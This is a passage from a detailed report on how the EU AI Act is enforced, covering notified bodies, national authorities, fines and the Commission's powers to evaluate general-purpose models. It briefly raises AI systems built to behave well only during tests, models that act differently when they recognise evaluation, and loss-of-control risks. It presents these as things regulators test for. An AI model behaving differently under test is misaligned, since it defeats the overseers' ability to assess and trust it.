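The AI Act should not cause a rush on the same scale. It exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, and it requires an outside assessor for far fewer products. But medical AI will go to the same notified bodies as other medical devices, and these bodies will need AI specialists, whom technology companies also want to hire. If an assessment takes 15 months, a manufacturer that wants to launch in August 2028 has to apply by May 2027. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which AI requirements it can drop for medical devices, so the manufacturer may have to apply before that decision.

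### Should providers assess themselves?

The most practical argument for internal control is that outside assessors have limited capacity. If every hiring tool, credit model and exam-marking system needed a certificate, the wait for assessment would delay good products as well as bad ones, and small companies would find the delay hardest to bear. Providers also know their systems better than an outsider who visits for a few weeks. Self-assessment is normal for many products with a CE marking, and a provider that signs a false declaration risks being fined and losing its market.

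That comparison with ordinary products has limits. A kettle manufacturer can test its product against a detailed standard, and customers will notice if it gives them a shock. But the provider of a hiring tool has to judge what is "appropriate" and "acceptable", and the people harmed if it judges too leniently never see the tool. Internal control therefore works least well where the requirements are vague and the harm is hard to see, as is the case for many of the uses in Annex III.

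An outside assessor may still give false results if the company being assessed chooses and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

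Providers normally choose and pay their notified bodies, as companies in Gujarat did their auditors. Assessing AI differs from measuring smoke, and notified bodies are supervised more strictly than those auditors were. The AI Act's rules on independence and on sharing information about refusals also help, but notified bodies still have an interest in keeping customers. For systems under the AI Office, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat. Extending that arrangement to all biometric systems would probably improve the quality of assessments more than simply requiring more of them.

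Trial audits suggest that much of the difficulty in auditing AI is organisational. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-based Auditing*, followed an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca's AI governance for 12 months. The main problems were agreeing on common standards across a decentralised company, deciding what the audit should cover, getting staff to change how they worked and measuring whether anything had improved. A study of one large company that volunteered cannot show how often audits catch unsafe systems, but it does suggest that a first internal assessment will take longer than the three short steps of Annex VI imply.

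A provider can also develop and test its system in a regulatory sandbox, under an authority's supervision for a limited time before release, and use the authority's report as evidence in the conformity assessment. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned. The first high-risk rules apply four months after that deadline, too soon for most providers to go through a sandbox beforehand.

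The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, found that financial technology companies admitted to the UK regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the following two years. Investors evidently valued the supervision, or the signal that a regulator had selected the company. The study did not measure whether the products became safer, which is what an AI authority would need to know.

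The Commission can, without a new law, require notified bodies to assess systems for some or all of the remaining Annex III uses, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under Article 43(6), it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well internal control works, it would need authorities to re-examine a random sample of self-assessed systems and publish how many failed. Complaints alone would not show the failure rate, because applicants rejected by a system rarely know what it got wrong.

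## How national authorities will police AI systems

Market surveillance authorities will often be the first outsiders to examine a high-risk system. They can demand documents and data, order companies to correct or withdraw systems, and impose fines. Their procedures have applied since 2 August 2026, but until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the authorities can use them mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of Article 50.

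### Who supervises which system

Each member state chooses its own authorities, but Article 74 specifies who should supervise several kinds of AI system, and Article 75 reserves some systems for the AI Office.

| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Most systems in Annex III, such as hiring tools and exam marking | The market surveillance authority that the member state has chosen |
| AI in products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product, unless the state names another |
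| Systems that banks and other financial institutions sell or use for their financial services, such as credit scoring | The financial supervisor, unless the state names another |
| High-risk systems for policing, migration, border control, courts and elections | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions |
| Systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) |
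| Systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |

National authorities still supervise some systems even if one company makes both the model and the system. These exceptions cover AI in Annex I products, safety components of critical infrastructure, systems for courts, and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

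The hiring-software company from earlier sections rents its language model from an unrelated developer, so a national authority supervises the company. If the developer sold a rival hiring tool built on the same model, the AI Office would supervise the developer. Employers using either tool would still answer to a national authority. A rejected applicant is unlikely to know who made the model and could easily complain to the wrong office. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is both the central complaints body and the main market surveillance authority, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

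Data protection authorities also have their own powers whenever an AI system handles personal data. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a German compliance guide, argues that these authorities usually matter more to companies using AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does. This is plausible at least until December 2027, because data protection law already applies to hiring tools and credit models, while the high-risk rules do not yet.

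### What the AI Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The original Act let the AI Office supervise systems that a developer had built on its own model, but it did not expressly exclude national authorities from doing so. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. It also extends that competence to systems from other companies in the same group and to AI in very large platforms and search engines. A Council document published by Table.Briefings (2026) shows that the division of work was still politically unsettled in April 2026.

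The legislators wanted more coherent and effective supervision of systems with a wide reach, according to the recitals. The Commission already supervises the models themselves, as well as very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Without centralised supervision, 27 authorities might each question the developer of a popular chatbot about the same fault, and none would have direct powers over the underlying model.

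Centralisation also creates a single point of failure. If a national authority suspects the provider of such a system, it can only send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If it declines, it must give reasons, but the national authority cannot take over the case against the provider.

The AI Office therefore needs enough staff to take on cases from the whole EU. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people in July. The AI Omnibus calls for adequate resources, including permanent technical experts, but only in a recital and subject to the EU's normal budget process. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

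For the systems assigned to it, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to explain how its system works. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary. A company can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding instead of finding an infringement.

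If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion of annual turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments, infringements and penalties, and name the companies. Article 99 requires only a yearly report to the Commission on national fines, so the public may find the AI Office's cases easier to follow.

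### From a warning sign to a ban

Suppose the hiring-software company launches its product in Germany in January 2028. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the product's performance for as long as customers use it, following a plan in the technical documentation. The plan might require the company to compare each quarter how often the software wrongly rejects applicants from different groups. The company needs data from employers to do this, but Article 72 does not itself require employers to supply any.

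The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026. The change gives providers more freedom but leaves them only three months between the guidance deadline and the first high-risk rules.

In spring 2028, the company's data show that the software wrongly rejects qualified applicants with foreign degrees twice as often as others. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination counts.

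The company might argue that a statistical gap does not prove discrimination. Article 73 requires a report once a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, but this test concerns what caused an incident, not when a suspicious pattern becomes one. A cautious company would report the gap anyway. Before telling the authority, the company must also avoid retraining the model in a way that could destroy evidence.

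An authority may first learn of a problem through a complaint. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain, including people whom the system has not affected. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and does not require it to reach a decision. By contrast, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, complainants can go to court if they hear nothing from an authority for three months.

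From December 2027, certain deployers must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to the authority. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. An authority could learn of a risky use from an assessment before anyone complains.

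Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. General product-surveillance law also lets inspectors obtain samples under a cover identity. To test a hiring tool, for example, they could pose as a customer and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in where the applicant studied.

The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and if tests and audits based on the provider's material have failed to settle the matter. This limit protects trade secrets and probably does little harm here, because how the tool evaluates CVs depends mostly on the model's parameters, which nobody can interpret by reading the source code. The authority would learn more by running test CVs through the tool.

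If the authority cannot get missing information about the rented language model despite making all appropriate efforts, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

An equality body or another authority that protects fundamental rights can ask for the documents too. The AI Omnibus routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. This saves companies from answering several authorities, but the requesting body now depends on how quickly the market surveillance authority works. The requesting body can also ask for a technical test of the system if the documents are not enough.

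Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers every requirement of the Act that applies to the system, so an investigation into discrimination could also uncover missing logs or weak security.

| Step | Usual deadline | Special cases |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports a serious incident | 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer learns of it | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
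| Authority takes appropriate measures after the report | 7 days | None |
| Authority completes its evaluation | None | None |
| Provider corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | At most 15 working days | Less if the authority or a product law says so |
| Other authorities or the Commission object to a national ban | 3 months after notification | 30 days for prohibited practices |
| Commission decides on a disputed ban | 6 months after notification | 60 days for prohibited practices |

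The evaluation is the only step without a deadline and is likely to take the longest. Once the authority finds an infringement, the hiring company has at most fifteen working days to correct it. That would rarely be enough time to collect better data, retrain a model and repeat the conformity assessment, so the company would probably have to withdraw the product or switch off its ranking function while it worked on a solution.

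If the company does neither, the German authority must take provisional measures, such as banning sales in Germany, and notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the other authorities must restrict the product as well.

The French authority might object because the product worked well in its own tests on French applications. The Commission would then consult the German authority and the company, and decide whether the ban was justified. If it was, every member state would have to act against the product. Otherwise, Germany would have to lift the ban. For AI in products such as medical devices, authorities follow the procedure in the relevant product law if it gives equivalent protection.

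An authority can also order changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. It might need this power if a provider followed a harmonised standard that turned out to have a gap.

**Wrongly claimed exemptions.** Article 80 covers providers that have wrongly classified an Annex III system as not high-risk. An authority can search the EU database for suspicious entries, for instance a product registered as performing a "preparatory task" but advertised as finding the best candidates. If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply.

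The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline for bringing the system into compliance, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A company that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time should avoid a fine under Article 80. But intent is hard to prove, which gives companies some reason to claim a doubtful exemption and wait. An authority could weaken that incentive by checking a sample of registered exemptions early, which would leave companies less time to profit from the claim.

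### How large the fines can be

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is whichever is lower. The table compares a company with a turnover of €10 billion to a small one with a turnover of €8 million.

| Infringement | Fixed amount or share of turnover | Maximum for the large company | Maximum for the small company |
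|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €560,000 |
| Breach of most other duties of providers and deployers, including Article 50 | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €240,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given in reply to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €80,000 |

Under the general rule, the small company could face a €35 million fine, more than four times its annual turnover. The special rule makes the company's maximum fine proportionate to its size.

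The AI Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined at most €3 million for breaching Article 50, but up to €35 million for a prohibited practice. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €3.5 million for a prohibited practice, which rises tenfold if it grows into a small mid-cap.

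Fines will often be much lower than the maximum. Authorities must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement, the number of people affected, whether the company acted intentionally, and whether it cooperated. They must also consider fines other authorities have imposed for the same conduct.

Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a city that misuses a welfare system might face a fine in one country but not in another. The EDPS can fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches.

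Article 99's list of duties that carry the 3% fine does not include Article 73, which requires providers to report incidents. National penalty rules therefore have to cover a provider that fails to report an incident, unless the authority can link the failure to a duty on the list. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose the 3% fine for a breach of any provision of the Act that applies to them.

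### Which countries are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted national contact points for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list. An April copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* includes the same eight countries and marks the decisions in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as not yet final.

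The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, had a higher count on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve had made partial progress, and six had designated neither. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, which brings the number of countries with both to at least ten. Other countries may have followed, as Poland's lower house had passed its law just before the June count.

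These counts measure different things, and none of them shows whether an authority can do its job. The institute lists Denmark as ready because a law in force since August 2025 designates its Agency for Digital Government. But on 6 August 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* that Denmark still had no designated supervisor and no way for people to complain. Both could be right if the 2025 law did not cover the transparency duties that had just begun.

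By contrast, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that every member state met the 2025 deadline and that the EU's initial list contained about 2,000 authorities. This number probably includes the many offices that already check toys, machines and other products. The EU is short of authorities with a clear mandate for AI and people who understand it, rather than product inspectors in general.

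The countries have organised the work in different ways:

- *Cyprus* has one body, the Commissioner of Communications, for all the main roles.
- *Ireland* has designated 15 existing bodies and planned a National AI Office to coordinate them.
- *Italy* has given market surveillance to its cybersecurity agency.
- *Hungary* has made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority.

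Article 70 requires authorities to act independently and impartially. This could be difficult for a minister whose main job is to promote business, especially if the company under investigation is a large local employer. Ireland's arrangement, which divides the work among 15 bodies, keeps decisions with specialists but needs more coordination. For example, a hospital that buys software to rank job applicants and triage patients could have to deal with two of them.

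In Germany, the government has given the Bundesnetzagentur one new digital law after another to enforce without planning more posts for its services and platforms division. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, describes the gap between the agency's current staff and its calculated need as enormous. The country's testing companies welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision at the agency, but TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* called for capacity to be built up quickly. Testing companies gain business from more supervision, but the staffing shortage supports their argument.

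Even specialists will find it hard to compare countries' resources. Governments must report on their authorities' staff and funding every two years. The reports go to the Commission and the AI Board, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them.

### Will enforcement be uneven?

Schrepel, who studies competition and digital law, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (2026). More than half of them apply the AI Act. According to the paper's summary, he concludes that enforcement now tests the EU's single market more than national rules do. CMS also sees a risk of fragmentation in the decentralised approach.

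Experience with the GDPR suggests that national authorities may enforce the AI Act unevenly. The GDPR has applied in every member state since 2018, but national authorities enforce it very differently. According to the Commission's July 2024 report on the law, Germany had imposed about 2,100 fines and Finland 20, or roughly 25 per million people in Germany and fewer than four in Finland. The number of fines is a crude measure, since an authority may prefer warnings or orders, but companies' behaviour alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

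The GDPR also caused delays that the AI Act may avoid. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country of a company's main European office normally takes the lead, so Ireland handles many of the cases against large technology companies. It opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. After other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, issued a binding decision. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021.

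The AI Act has no such lead authority for systems under national supervision. The German authority can investigate an Irish hiring tool sold in Germany without waiting for Ireland, so an inactive authority in one country cannot block the others. But because no country has to go first, several authorities might investigate the same well-known product while none looks at an obscure one. The AI Office supervises most of the largest developers' own systems, and a long queue could form there as it did in Ireland.

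A provider could make an AI system behave well only in tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, and the cheating would be harder to find than in an engine. European authorities approved the cars for years without discovering software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. American authorities exposed it in 2015. In response, the EU gave the Commission power to test cars itself and to fine manufacturers. National authorities already had the relevant powers, but some had little reason to look closely at companies important to their own economies.

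Supporters of the AI Act's structure can reply that it gives national authorities several ways to coordinate. They meet in the AI Board, where they can share methods and evidence. They can investigate jointly with each other or the Commission if a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in two or more countries. The Commission must also designate testing centres that advise authorities, so Malta would not need its own laboratory to test a language model.

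Uuk reports that at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices, and the Board adopted rules for electing a chair for a two-year term.

Cooperation will help willing authorities that lack expertise, but it will do less about unwilling ones because the AI Board cannot order an authority to open a case. The Commission can overrule a national ban, but only after an authority has imposed one, and the procedure does not let it raise a fine that seems too low. Although the European Data Protection Board has stronger powers, the EU still found it necessary to adopt new procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases.

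The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to designate an authority, but such cases often take years. Enforcement will therefore probably be most uneven for systems such as hiring and exam software from smaller companies, because only national authorities police them and the harm is hard to notice. It should be more consistent for medical devices, which have experienced supervisors in most countries.

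### Action so far

No national authority appears to have announced a fine for breaching the prohibitions or Article 50 by early December 2026. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the rules on national penalties since August 2025, but the Act's procedures for investigations and complaints started only in August 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of how strict authorities will be.

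The European Commission has opened an online tool for complaints about systems the AI Office supervises, and a separate tool for whistleblowers who work with providers. When enforcement began, the Commission also urged member states to designate their authorities and give them enough resources.

Data protection authorities have already acted against a practice that the AI Act now prohibits. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of facial images from the internet for a search tool that it sold to police forces. Under the GDPR, Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with the French authority's order.

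The four authorities reached similar conclusions about the same conduct, which suggests that enforcement can be consistent when an infringement is flagrant. But they struggled to make a company with no European office comply. The AI Act's higher fines would not solve this. An authority might achieve more by acting against the company's EU customers, because the ban on such databases also covers the use of systems that build or expand them.

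## How the Commission supervises and fines general-purpose model providers

Under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, which it does through the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a provider of a breach can only ask the Commission to act. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have fined anyone by early December.

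| Power | When the Commission can use it | Consequence for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance | A possible fine for silence or a false answer |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | A possible fine for refusing access |
| Request measures, up to taking the model off the market (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | A possible fine for not carrying them out |
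| Impose a fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent infringement | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can skip steps. For example, it does not need to test a model to prove that the provider has published no summary of its training data.

Before any of the first three steps, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider about matters such as its internal tests and safeguards. The European Commission calls its compliance talks a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Talks are quicker than proceedings, and engineers may speak more freely in them than lawyers do in writing, but outsiders cannot tell whether a provider has convinced the AI Office or is stalling.

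### Where suspicions come from

The Scientific Panel is the AI Office's main outside source of warnings. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country.

Under Article 90, the Panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf. Without this power, most members, who work at universities, would see only what companies publish. According to the European Commission, the Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor new models,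 and AI that improves itself. No qualified alert appears to have become public so far.

Companies that build on a model may notice problems before anyone else. Under Article 89, they can complain to the AI Office, but they must give reasons and describe the facts. The hiring-software company from earlier sections might hesitate to complain because it depends on the developer of its language model. The AI Office promises confidentiality, but companies that volunteer documents accept that the developer's outside lawyers may see them if the case leads to proceedings.

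People who work with a provider can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. They may know facts that appear in no document, such as a bad test result that managers left out of a Model Report. EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but an engineer in San Francisco would find it hard to rely on that protection against an American employer.

The public has no equivalent channel for complaints about models, since the European Commission's online complaint tool covers only AI *systems*. A novelist who thinks a developer ignored her copyright reservation can write to the AI Office, but Article 89 gives her no right to lodge a complaint.

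### Simple requests, decisions and false answers

A request under Article 91 can cover the documentation that the Act already requires and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its purpose and legal basis, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

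The AI Omnibus brought EU competition law's distinction between a *simple request* for information and a *decision* requiring it into the AI Act, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company does not have to answer a simple request about its chatbot, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office demands information by decision, the company must answer in full and can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice.

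Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires providers to supply the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. On a literal reading, a model provider risks a fine by ignoring even the first request. Stan (2026) also reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is enough for a fine.

The Commission's practice looks gentler. Its first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission will probably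 keep to these two stages, since a fine for ignoring a letter called "simple" would be hard to defend in court. A provider gains little by not replying, because missing information is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

A model provider that gives a false answer at either stage can be fined as much as one that breaches the safety duties. The maximum fine for a false answer is much lower for providers of AI systems. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million if the false answer concerns its model and €100 million if it concerns its chatbot.

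Article 101 also lacks the lower maximum that Article 99 gives small companies. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is the fixed amount of €15 million. A model developer with a turnover of €8 million could in theory be fined nearly twice its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

A provider is liable only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A company that tells the AI Office it tested a model for 20 days when it tested for five can hardly call that an honest mistake. A statement that its safeguards are "adequate" is much harder to prove false, because the AI Office would probably have to test the model itself.

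### What evaluators can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. The Office can assess compliance if the provider's information is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert, without having to show that any information is missing.

The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. When the Commission wants access to a model, it must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and may include:

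- *An API*, a connection through which the evaluators' software can send the model thousands of questions and collect its answers.
- *Internal access*, which can go as far as the access the provider gives its own employees.
- *Source code*, for instance to check how a filter around the model works.
- *Model weights*, another name for the parameters. With these, evaluators can retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear.
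- *Hosting infrastructure*, the computers on which the model runs. Evaluators need this to check whether the provider protects the model against theft.
- *The system state*, meaning what goes on inside the system while it responds. Evaluators may inspect and change it, which could help them find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

CMS reported in spring 2026 that a draft of the regulation included weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission kept both after a four-week consultation.

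The decision can also set minimum technical standards, such as how quickly the model must respond. This prevents a provider from obstructing an evaluation while formally cooperating. For example, 100,000 test conversations would take 69 days at one a minute, but less than three hours at ten a second.

The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the next version to answer them well without making it safer. But under the Code of Practice, companies should track access to their weights to detect theft, and a provider that cannot see what evaluators are doing may miss an intruder using an evaluator's account. The Commission should therefore limit such orders to the content of the tests where it can, and leave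 intact the provider's record of who copies the weights.

### Independent experts

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, use a public procurement procedure, or select people through an open call, from which it may build a standing list.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. It must also consider the expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months with any model provider, including competitors of the one under evaluation. The experts declare their interests and must have adequate information security.

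None of these links automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the best experts, because few people outside the companies know how to test a leading model, and those who do often learned through agreements with developers. METR, for example, has assessed AI agents inside four of the largest developers. The Commission may have to choose between an evaluator with recent industry ties and one who has never worked with a leading model.

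The provider can object in writing to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. This high standard makes it hard for providers to delay an evaluation by objecting, but it also gives them little protection against an expert whose independence is merely doubtful.

### Measures, commitments and interim bans

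The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures the Commission can request. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and EU representatives; to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one; or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that fails to comply can be fined.

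The first item on Article 93's list leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties. If a company protects its model badly against theft, the Commission would therefore have to evaluate the model before it could request better protection as a risk-reducing measure. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before the more drastic step of withdrawing the model, but a court would expect that step to be proportionate, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate the model in both cases. The Commission can also fine the company for breaching Article 55 without using Article 93.

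Model providers also have the procedural rights of general product-surveillance law where they need them, according to the recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, such as letting only vetted users give the model hacking tools. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Binding commitments reduce the risk sooner than a long dispute would, but other companies do not learn whether the original conduct was illegal. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the provider's information was misleading, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

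How well a withdrawal works depends on how the provider distributes the model. If the model runs only on the provider's own servers, the provider can cut off European customers within hours. If anyone can download it, the provider can remove the official copy, but thousands of other copies will remain on computers it does not control.

A withdrawal would also harm businesses that have done nothing wrong. The hiring-software company would have to find another language model at short notice and repeat its tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to list the loss of a model in the EU as a separate project risk and to test an alternative in advance. Cornelißen notes that US government decisions can also cut off access, as in June 2026, when two of Anthropic's models were blocked.

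In urgent cases the Commission can order *interim measures* before it opens proceedings, including a ban on making a model available. It needs evidence that at first sight points to an infringement, and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. For example, if a whistleblower showed the AI Office that a company had hidden alarming test results for a model due out in three days, even ten working days for comments would be too long.

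The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge. The Act's articles on model providers do not mention such measures and authorised the Commission only to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A company under an interim ban could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislators had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to take a model off the market and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner. No court has considered the question yet.

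### From opening a case to a fine

The Commission can use all its investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings for a fine. Once it has opened proceedings and reached preliminary findings, it must send the findings to the provider and allow at least 21 days for a response. The provider can request more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline.

The response must be in writing and no longer than 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters per page. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count towards the limit. The regulation does not mention an oral hearing, so a company with a complicated technical defence has to fit it into those pages or persuade the Commission to meet.

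The provider gets access to the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It can then see every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities, but they may not share it with the provider. These limits protect a small developer that has complained about a large one. They also make the defence harder, because the engineers who know the model best cannot read all the evidence against the company.

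If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. If a downstream developer's complaint started the case, the Commission must hear that developer first.

When the Commission imposes a fine, *Article 101* requires it to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. A company that signed the Code and followed most of it could therefore expect a lower fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

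The Commission has five years from the day of the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, as when a company never publishes its training summary, the five years start only when it ends. The period restarts each time the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, but the total cannot exceed ten years. Time the case spends before the Court does not count.

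If a company gave a misleading answer on 15 September 2026, the Commission would have until September 2031 to fine it. A follow-up request in June 2029 would move the deadline to June 2034, and further steps could extend it to September 2036 at the latest, unless the case went to court. The model would be long out of use by then, so a late fine can punish the company but does little to control a current risk. Once a decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine.

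The AI Office lacks two powers over models that it has over AI systems. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but, unlike the rules on AI systems, sets no rate for them. The articles on models do not mention inspections of business premises. Many leading developers sell AI systems built on their own models, so the AI Office could inspect them as providers of those systems. It may use what it finds for the purposes of the whole Act, probably including a case about the model.

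### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August, Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August. Mätzler dates the letters to 24 August. Some reports mention 1 September, but that was the day of a press briefing at which the Commission confirmed the requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

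One set of questions concerned safety and security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, including by protecting the buildings and computers where the models run. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. The Code of Practice contains detailed commitments on all of these matters, so companies that follow it should have had much of the answer ready.

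The other set, on copyright and transparency, went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many summaries contained very little information.

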